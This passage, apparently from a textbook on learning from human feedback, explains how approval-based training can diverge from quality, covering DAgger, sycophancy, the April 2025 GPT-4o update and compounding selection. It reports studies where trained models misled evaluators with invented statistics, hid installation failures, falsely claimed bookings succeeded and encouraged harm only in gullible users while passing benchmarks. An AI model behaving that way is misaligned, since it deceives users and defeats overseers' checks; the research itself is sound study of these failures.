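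Penalizing an attempt for a missing verdict is sometimes a mistake. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes attempts that went ungraded because the testing software failed before it evaluated the code. These attempts contained no evidence about the policy, and scoring them −1 would have taught the policy to avoid whatever it had written. The developers added retries and left the remaining ungraded attempts out of both the group averages and the loss. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives −1 to invalid attempts but 0 to genuine attempts that ran out of turns, on the grounds that a further penalty would discourage exploration.

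A simple formula separates these situations. Let $r(y)$ be the average reward that output $y$ would earn if every attempt got a verdict, and let $m(y)$ be the probability that its verdict goes missing. If the developer drops the ungraded attempts, or scores them 0, the output's average contribution to training is

$$\big(1-m(y)\big)\,r(y).$$

If testing software crashes on 20% of attempts regardless of their content, every contribution shrinks by a fifth and the ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change if $m$, the chance that a verdict goes missing, depends on the output. For example, an output worth −0.25 whose verdict goes missing 80% of the time contributes −0.05, so it ranks above an honest attempt worth −0.15.

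A large $m$ can cause problems even if the policy doesn't exploit it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good attempts were long enough to hit the length cap. Leaving them out discarded most of each batch, and learning stalled without any visible error. Raising the cap fixed the problem.

When a human overseer gives no verdict, the reason is often unclear. A developer who closes an automated review comment may have fixed the problem or found the comment useless. In August 2026, GitHub began letting developers state why they were resolving a Copilot comment, which makes the reason for closing it clear (GitHub, 2026).

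Another approach is to learn from what the programmer eventually writes, whether or not the assistant displayed anything. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for code completion at Tencent in *Echo*. Their system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished working there, and extracts what is now between the two. A second language model trims this to the code she needed at the time of the request. If she needed no new code there, the correct output is empty.

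Under this scheme, a case still produces a training example when the assistant displayed nothing. Dong and colleagues had to limit the number of empty examples, because too many made the model too reluctant to suggest anything. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten non-empty ones worked best. Over five months the accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of all code that the assistant wrote rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher accept rate did not mean less accepted code overall. The examples still depend on the policy, since an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code that the system later extracts. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that a programmer's final code may be a quick workaround.

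### When a changed mix of cases distorts learning

It might seem that any change in the mix of cases must bias the next model. Hardt proves that it need not. Let $w(x)>0$ be the factor by which deployment makes case $x$ more or less common than in a fixed reference distribution $D_0$. With squared loss, the next predictor $f$ minimises

$$\int w(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-v)^2\mid x\big]\,dD_0(x).$$

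If $f$ can take a separate value for each case, the best value is the average verdict on that case, and multiplying the case's loss by a positive number does not change that value. For example, if programmers accept 40% of contested edits, the best prediction for those edits is 40% whether they make up 30% of the log or 3%. Hardt shows that the same holds for language models that predict the next word, as long as every relevant context stays in the data.

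The result no longer holds if some cases disappear. Where $w(x)=0$, the loss does not depend on $f(x)$, so the model extrapolates its prediction from other cases. A reward model has the same problem if one kind of output disappears, even if the case itself stays common. Long edits almost disappeared from the coding assistant's second log.

Accept rates estimated from few verdicts are also unreliable. With 3,000 verdicts on contested edits, an estimated 40% accept rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 30 verdicts, the standard error is about 9 points, and the next policy may drop these edits because the sample happened to contain too many rejections. After that, few new verdicts arrive to correct the mistake.

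A model with too little capacity must compromise between kinds of cases, and the mix of cases in the log determines which kinds it predicts worse. For example, if programmers accept 65% of renamings and 35% of rewrites, a very simple model may have to give both the same prediction. With equal numbers of each, the best single prediction is 50%, which is 15 points off for both. If renamings make up 90% of the log, the best prediction is 62%, which is 3 points off for renamings and 27 for rewrites. Large networks can tell renamings from rewrites, but they may still fail to fit every rare kind of case. Hardt adds that a single gradient step, unlike a complete fit, depends on the mix of cases even in his simple model. Loops that make a small update every few hours are probably closer to the single step.

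More data and a bigger network are no help when the selection depends on something that the training data leave out. Copilot's old filter used the programmer's response to the previous suggestion. Suppose that programmers accept 50% of suggestions right after accepting one and 20% right after rejecting one, and that the two situations are equally common, for an average of 35%. A filter displays every suggestion after an acceptance but only a quarter of those after a rejection. The observed accept rate is then

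$$\frac{0.5\times0.50+0.125\times0.20}{0.5+0.125}=44\%.$$

A company can recover the 50%, the 20% and the average of 35% if it logs the previous response. Otherwise, it will train its next model to predict 44%, no matter how many verdicts it collects.

### Asking an expert about the learner's own mistakes

In imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, researchers deliberately let the policy determine which cases the expert judges. A policy trained only on the expert's performance sees none of the situations its mistakes lead to. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, an early error can take it to an unfamiliar state, after which it errs at every remaining step. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of errors can reach $T^2\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did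 not compound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") to prevent this. In each round the current policy acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state that the policy reached, and the developer adds these answers to all the earlier ones and fits the next policy to the whole collection. With enough data per round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

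$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

$J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

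In a kart-racing game, a policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it saw, because nearly all of them looked alike. DAgger's policy stopped falling after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only to copy the expert got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and never had to get free. DAgger's policy also got stuck, but it was shown what the expert would do there and learned to escape. Letting the expert act part of the time in early rounds worked slightly better than leaving the policy in full control, possibly because the policy otherwise filled the data with copies of the same stuck position.

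DAgger needs the expert's answer for every state the policy visits, so the policy cannot avoid being judged, whereas Tab collects verdicts only when the policy displays something. DAgger also treats the expert's action as correct everywhere, even in odd situations the expert would never have got into. Its guarantee compares the policy with the expert, so a policy can meet the bound while copying the expert's errors.

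### Corrections that people choose to give

Few people will label every step of a robot's run. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two common alternatives. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor watches and decides when to take control, and in ThriftyDAgger, the decision depends on estimates of how novel and how risky the situation is. Both reduce the supervisor's work, but steps where nobody intervenes get no label.

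Supervisors may correct a reasonable action because of the steps before it, or let a bad one pass, so an uncorrected step isn't necessarily one they approved of. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm over 24 runs. They trained a reference model to estimate how good each action was. By that measure, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. Takeovers followed several steps in which the robot had stopped making progress.

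The corrections were often worse than the reference policy's choice, and worse than what people did when they demonstrated the task from the start. In a further test with four people, HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, did worse than a method that used them only as hints about where to explore. The samples are small and the quality scores depend on a trained model, but the results count against DAgger's assumption that the expert is right in every state.

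In some newer systems, software decides when to call the person. *AutoIntervene* (2026) reports that automatic switching raised a robot policy's average success rate by 49.1 percentage points over seven tasks, with about 74% less extra recording time than additional full demonstrations. Automatic switching also did better than manual switching, partly because people handed back control late and so recorded stretches that the policy could already manage. After each intervention, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) also adjusts its threshold for calling the expert. This makes good use of the expert's time, but if the software does not recognise a failure, the expert is not called to correct it.

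Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) suggest in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that supervisors may take over later as a policy improves, because they come to trust it to recover from small errors. If a robot leaves its path and the supervisor grabs the controls just before it would hit a tree, the robot learns from the data to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues model this delay with a tolerance $\alpha$, in which the supervisor takes over once recent errors add up to more than $\alpha$. If a car accumulates 0.5 units of error per second, the supervisor takes over after about two seconds when $\alpha$ is 1 and about eight when $\alpha$ is 4.

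They modelled growing trust by raising the tolerance over time, so their experiments do not measure how quickly trust grows in practice. Their human experts did sometimes react too late, or wait to see whether the car would recover by itself. Policies learned less from delayed corrections than from prompt ones. To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues had experts report how late they had stepped in, and used the answers to estimate which earlier actions had caused the problem. In simulated driving, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

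## How outputs and their framing become easier to approve

An overseer who has three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments) can read about 750 words at an ordinary speed, or a fifth of the passage. For the rest, she relies on whether the answer quotes the passage, sounds sure and holds together. Training then makes the model more likely to produce whatever features the approved answers share, including those that have nothing to do with being right.

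Suppose that a share $c$ of outputs is correct, and that overseers approve a share $t$ of the correct outputs and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share $f$ is the *false positive rate*. The overall approval rate is then

$$a=c\,t+(1-c)\,f.$$

A policy can raise $a$ by raising any of the three numbers, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Change in the policy | Correct outputs | Approval of correct outputs | Approval of wrong outputs | Overall approval | Mistaken verdicts |
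|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| More correct outputs | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Clearer correct outputs | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| More convincing wrong outputs | 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Each change raises approval by ten points, so a reward based on verdicts is the same for all of them. The column of mistaken verdicts shows how they differ, but a developer can fill it in only with *gold labels*, which are verdicts from a source she treats as the truth.

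Since the reward does not distinguish between these changes, the outcome depends on which features of the starting policy's outputs go with high scores. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an output has some feature, such as a confident tone, and 0 if it lacks it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the best policy under a KL penalty changes the frequency of the feature by

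$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\big).$$

The feature spreads if it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\tau}$ among the starting policy's outputs, whatever the reason for the high scores. For example, suppose 20% of outputs sound confident and score 0.1 points higher than the others, with $\tau=0.1$. Training then raises their share to about 40%, and a later round would start from there. If only 1% sound confident at first, the same advantage raises their share to 2.7%.

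When the penalty is weak, average scores can be a poor guide to which outputs become more common. Suppose that nine in ten confident outputs score 0.1 points below the cautious ones, and the tenth scores 0.5 points above them. Confident outputs then score slightly lower on average, and with $\tau=1$ their share falls a little below 20%. With a weaker penalty, $\tau=0.1$, the rare high-scoring outputs raise that share to 79%.

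### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with human participants whether training makes a model's answers more correct or only more likely to be approved. They cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when they are assertive, long or flattering, and that a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer, worse answers. In their view, nobody had shown that an ordinary training run would make a model better at misleading people.

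The study used two tasks with independent gold labels. The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers to a question about the passage and argued for it. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answers. The programming task came from APPS, where a program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average. For both tasks, training started from a small model with seven billion parameters.

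For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a task-specific reward model and another against a general one. The task-specific model was fitted to people's judgements of such answers and arguments, and the general one to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

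Then 35 experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but approval and mistaken verdicts both rose:

| Training run | Gain in approval | Mistaken verdicts | False positive rate |
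|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the task-specific run, the evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise in those rates. The evaluators also did not put in less effort. On question answering, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the run.

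Before training, the policy often made its errors easy to spot, for instance by defending one answer and then concluding with the other. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and supported it with quotations and statistics, some of them invented. Its incorrect programs crashed less often on unusual inputs, the failure evaluators look for first. In one example, the new program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the old one, but it passed every test the evaluator had thought of.

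Time pressure explains only part of the rise in mistaken verdicts. The rise was largest in the run whose task-specific reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit. In the programming run, Wen and colleagues built the evaluators' shortcut into the reward, so the result shows what happens if oversight is that shallow, but not how common such oversight is. The experiment also covers only two tasks, and larger models may behave differently.

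A developer can't easily catch the problem by spot-checking outputs, because she can be persuaded as easily as the evaluators. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had detected flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than guessing on the models they trained.

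### When better presentation is a real improvement

A gain in approval without a gain in correctness isn't always deception, because presentation is part of what people need. A correct program that nobody can follow is hard to check or repair, and a reader who doubts a correct answer may act on a wrong one. Overseers who reward clear explanations could therefore be asking for something useful.

A further experiment by Wen and colleagues gives this reply some support. They trained the same models on the gold labels, so that only correct answers and programs earned a reward, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 test questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, the reward had not improved the explanations. Evaluators who found them unconvincing often chose "unsure", so rewarding correctness alone can leave people unable to recognise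 a correct answer.

The same run is also evidence against the idea that the original gains came mostly from clearer outputs. False positives rose far less under the correct reward, which indicates that the increase came from flaws in the ordinary reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Clearer correct outputs would have made evaluators more accurate, as in the third row of the invented figures, but evaluators became less accurate in all three runs. The wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on their own few tests.

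To tell whether outputs have become clearer or only more persuasive, a developer needs to compare approval rates for correct and wrong outputs on questions of the same difficulty. Another useful test is to give overseers more time. An extra hour should change few verdicts if overseers approved the outputs because they were clear, but many if they missed errors such as an invented statistic.

Counting suspect wording is easier but provides weaker evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with the top rating grew by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with literally true statements) became substantially more common. An unverified claim may be true, so a rise in such claims alone doesn't show that more responses were wrong.

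### Overseers who see only part of the work

Even a patient overseer cannot check what never reaches her screen. Lang and colleagues, whose installation assistant could discard its error messages, define two ways in which training can go wrong when overseers see only part of what happened. Let $G$ be the true value of a course of events and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the user estimates from what she sees. Her overestimation and underestimation errors are

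$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

The averages of $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ under a policy $\pi$ are $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, and the user's average overestimation and underestimation errors are $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$. RLHF that ignores the limits of the user's view seeks the policy that looks best, the one with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$) and the user overestimates it more (higher $\bar E^+$). It shows *overjustification* if it is actually worse (lower $J$) and the user underestimates it less (lower $\bar E^-$), which means it has given up some real value to make a good impression.

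Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always look the same to the user, RLHF can go wrong only through deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Suppose a policy $\pi^*$ is truly best but does not look best, and a policy $\pi'$ looks best but is not truly best. For every policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is, $J_{\text{obs}}-J$, equals by definition the user's average overestimation minus her average underestimation, $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$. This gap is larger for $\pi'$ because $\pi'$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse. The user must therefore overestimate $\pi'$ more than $\pi^*$, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

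In the paper's worked example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points, and a failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it. When the log ends after the driver installation, the user cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. She assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure, so she values such a log at $1-6\,p_H$ points.

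| What the assistant does after the driver | True value (success 50%) | Apparent value ($p_H=0.5$) | True value (success 10%) | Apparent value ($p_H=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any failure | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any failure | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |

When the assistant has an even chance of success and the user is trusting, hiding failures looks best to the user, although logging them is better. This is called deceptive inflation. When the chance of success is 10%, the assistant should stop, but a suspicious user would take the short log for a cover-up. Training then favours an attempt that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows the user that the assistant hid nothing. This is called overjustification. At these values, training favours hiding over logging whenever $p_H$,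 the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows no error, is below 5/6. Simulated training runs switched between hiding and logging exactly where the theory predicted.

Suspicion is therefore an imperfect defence. An overseer who has been misled by short logs may make the next policy more open about its failures, but also more likely to waste effort on proof. Lang and colleagues got better results when they built the user's beliefs into the reward learning. This produced the best policy in three of four simulated settings, but failed in the left-hand case of the table. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the method cannot learn the value of each from the user's verdicts. The method also requires the developer to know what users believe when they see a given log, and so far only simulated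 users have had beliefs simple enough for this.

### Agreement as an easy way to win approval

*Sycophancy* in a language model is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by confirming a mistake they have made. It can happen even when no information is hidden, since a person may read every word of an answer and approve of it because it agrees with them.

For sycophancy, the feature $g$ in Shapira and colleagues' formula is agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model which to score higher. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's verdicts, the reward model gives agreeing answers the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them is positive:

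$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}}\succ y_{\text{correct}})}{1-P(y_{\text{agree}}\succ y_{\text{correct}})}\right]>0.$$

Agreement can win most comparisons even when the reward model scores it lower than correction on average. For example, if agreement has a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten pairs and a 1% chance in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous, it wins about 54% of comparisons overall. But its average log-odds of winning is about −0.1, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

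Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common as the number of candidates grew, while on the rest it made sycophancy rarer. Preference training therefore does not always produce flattery, and its overall effect depends on which prompts people send. Because the model was explicitly told to agree or correct, the test answers may contrast more starkly than those a policy gives spontaneously.

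Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that judges favor agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. Someone who believes a myth, for example, would be more likely than an independent overseer to prefer an answer that repeats it. If the conjecture is right, feedback from users carries more of this bias than verdicts from independent overseers.

Sycophancy may begin before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five families of open models from the initial training on text to the released version in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured how much higher a model's log-probability was for its own answer than for a wrong one, which they called the *gap*. The *push* is how much the gap shrinks when the prompt contains a claim such as "I think the answer is B".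 A push of 3 changes the model's answer if the gap is 2, but not if it is 5.

Every model trained only on text already deferred to people's claims about the right answer, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly widened the margin by which a model preferred its initial answer over the alternatives. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its text-only version did, even though the claim influences it just as much.

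The tendency to give in to an objection changed differently over training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-only models mostly kept their correct answers, while all the later versions gave them up more often. In the Tülu-3 family, the version trained only to imitate example answers gave in most, and preference training then reduced the problem, whereas in OLMo-2 each stage made it worse. Training on preference verdicts can thus strengthen or weaken an existing tendency. Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with seven or eight billion parameters and read off a single answer letter, so models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

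This tendency is a problem for oversight, because questioning an answer is a natural way to check it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models learn to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that they were wrong. An overseer who challenges a correct answer may then get a wrong one that matches her doubts, and approve it. This explanation fits the behaviour observed in the study, but the researchers could not examine the models' internals to confirm it.

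### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a user who told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

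OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

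Before the release, the new version did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live experiment liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the new version because the test results and user feedback were favourable.

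The live experiment was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. Bai and colleagues' test with crowdworkers had the same weakness. The testers could object because they were asking whether the behaviour was right as well as whether they enjoyed it. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the live results look good.

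The episode is the clearest example from a deployed model of approval diverging from quality, but it does not isolate the cause. OpenAI described its assessment as preliminary and published no comparison between versions trained with and without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The weakening of the main reward signal may have mattered as much as the added influence of those ratings.

### When only a few users can be swayed

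Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that most users' good judgement does not outweigh the poor judgement of a few if the policy can tell the users apart. Suppose that 2% of users can be swayed, and that they give a thumbs-up to 90% of answers that encourage a harmful plan and 30% of honest ones, while everyone else approves 5% and 70%.

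| Policy | Approval among the 2% | Approval among the 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Encouraging every user would earn much lower approval than honesty, but encouraging only the users who welcome it earns 1.2 points more. A company that tracked overall approval would see a small improvement.

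Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with new conversations in each round. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket and could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, a case of deceptive inflation, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when that pleased the user.

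In a further experiment in the therapy setting, only 2% of users were easy to sway, and their background descriptions hinted at this. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and treated the others properly. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called such users gullible. Harmful behaviour also emerged in models of up to 27 billion parameters when all users were easy to sway.

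Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the policy that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the model before training, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm.

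Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though unevenly. In the booking setting, it stopped the policy from lying about success to avoid bad ratings, but the policy then avoided them in a subtler way, by asking whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather.

Language models played all of these users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The results show that training can find and exploit a small group of this kind, but they don't show that ChatGPT's users include such a group or that any product has exploited one. Paid overseers should be harder to target, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its output and can learn only what works on overseers in general. Williams and colleagues point out an exception in the work of Bai and colleagues,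 where crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model and then judged its replies. Those messages could reveal enough about each crowdworker for the policy to adapt to them.

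## How small advantages in approval grow over repeated training

A KL penalty limits how far one round of training can move a policy, but it doesn't limit the total movement over many rounds if each round starts from the version the last one produced. This buildup is easiest to follow in a loop without a reward model or a penalty, where the policy produces several outputs, a person picks one, and the company trains the next version to imitate the picks.

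Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only pictures that a user chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers repeatedly train new generators on pictures chosen this way.

### The selection update

Let $p_t(y)$ be the probability that version $t$ produces output $y$ for some case. The policy draws $K$ candidates independently, and the person picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The chance that the first candidate is $y$ is $p_t(y)$. The chance that it then wins is $e^{r(y)}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the candidates. Averaging over the $K-1$ rivals and adding up the $K$ positions gives the probability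 that the pick is $y$. If the next version reproduces the picks exactly, this is also its probability of producing $y$:

$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\,H_t(y),\qquad H_t(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}\sim p_t}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}e^{r(y_i)}}\right].$$

$H_t$ is the *selection factor*. Outputs with a factor above 1 become more common, and those with a factor below 1 become rarer. When there are many candidates, the sum in the denominator comes close to $K$ times its average, so

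$$H_t(y)\;\to\;\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_t}\,e^{r(z)}}.$$

This is called an *exponential tilt*. The denominator is the same for every output, so it cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's. After $t$ rounds with unchanged scores,

$$\frac{p_t(A)}{p_t(B)}=\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\;e^{\,t\,(r(A)-r(B))}.$$

Suppose that 10% of a policy's outputs are polished but wrong, and that this kind scores 0.2 points higher than the rest. In a direct comparison it would win 55% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. But each round adds 0.2 to its log-odds, which start at $\log(0.1/0.9)\approx-2.2$. They reach −0.2 after ten rounds and 1.8 after twenty:

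| Rounds | Picks from many candidates | Picks from two candidates | Policy restarted from the base each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 45% | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 86% | 44% | 12% |

The first round adds only two percentage points, which a company could easily miss when comparing one version with the next. Growth is about half as fast with two candidates instead of many, because the polished output is compared with only one other each time.

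Compounding increases whichever kind of output people favour, including correct outputs when people can recognise them. A correct kind of output that scores 0.2 points higher also grows from 10% to 86% of all outputs.

### Why a restarted policy does not compound

The last column of the table describes standard RLHF in which the company trains each new policy from the same base $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a KL penalty to that base. The formula for the best policy under such a penalty then gives

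$$\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{\,(r_t(A)-r_t(B))/\tau}.$$

The exponent does not depend on the number of rounds, so if the score gap divided by $\tau$ is 0.2, the share of polished outputs rises to 12% in the first round and returns to 12% in every later one. It can rise further only if the new reward model widens the score gap, for instance because overseers have come to like polished outputs more.

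If the company instead starts each round from the previous policy and penalises distance from it, the factors multiply again, and after $t$ rounds the exponent is $t\,(r(A)-r(B))/\tau$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that, in the limit of many candidates, $t$ rounds of picking and imitating produce the same policy as a single run of RLHF with $\tau=1/t$. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty weight of 0.1 and twenty to 0.05, so the overall penalty weakens with every round.

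Restarting also prevents real improvements from building up in the policy. Wolf and colleagues used simulations to compare ways of starting each round.

### Where selection leads when tastes stay fixed

Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest score the first version can reach. Selection therefore works fastest while the outputs differ a lot in score, and it stops when they all score the same. If the first version gives the top-scoring outputs some positive probability, the process ends with those outputs alone, in their original proportions to each other. Selection cannot invent anything, since an output with probability zero stays at zero.

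One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. When the chooser scored pictures by a classifier's estimate that they showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually made almost only aeroplanes.

A second test more closely resembles the situation of an overseer who wants good work of every kind. Each picture's score was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class, which rewards clear pictures. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became increasingly uneven. The coding assistant's long edits, which programmers had no time to read, became rare in much the same way.

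### When tastes follow the model

In the model of taste drift by Wei and colleagues, the chooser's scores change from round to round. Each output has a list of features $\varphi(y)$, scaled to length one, and its score is

$$r_t(y)=\gamma\,\langle w_t,\varphi(y)\rangle,$$

the sum of its features multiplied by the user's current weights $w_t$. The number $\gamma$ sets how sharply people choose. At $\gamma=0$ they pick at random, and at $\gamma=5$ an output that matches their taste perfectly is about 150 times as likely to win as one with a score of zero. After every round, the weights drift toward the new model's average features at the rate $\beta$.

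Shifts in overseers' tastes can change which kind of output wins. Suppose that 90% of an assistant's edits are short and 10% are long, and that programmers slightly prefer long ones, with weights of 0.6 for long and 0.4 for short. With $\gamma=1$ and many candidates, long edits have an advantage of 0.2. If tastes stay fixed, long edits overtake short ones after 11 rounds. If tastes shift with $\beta=0.1$, the programmers' preference for long edits weakens as they keep seeing short ones. After three rounds, when 87% of the edits are still short, the programmers prefer short edits, which then gain in every later round.

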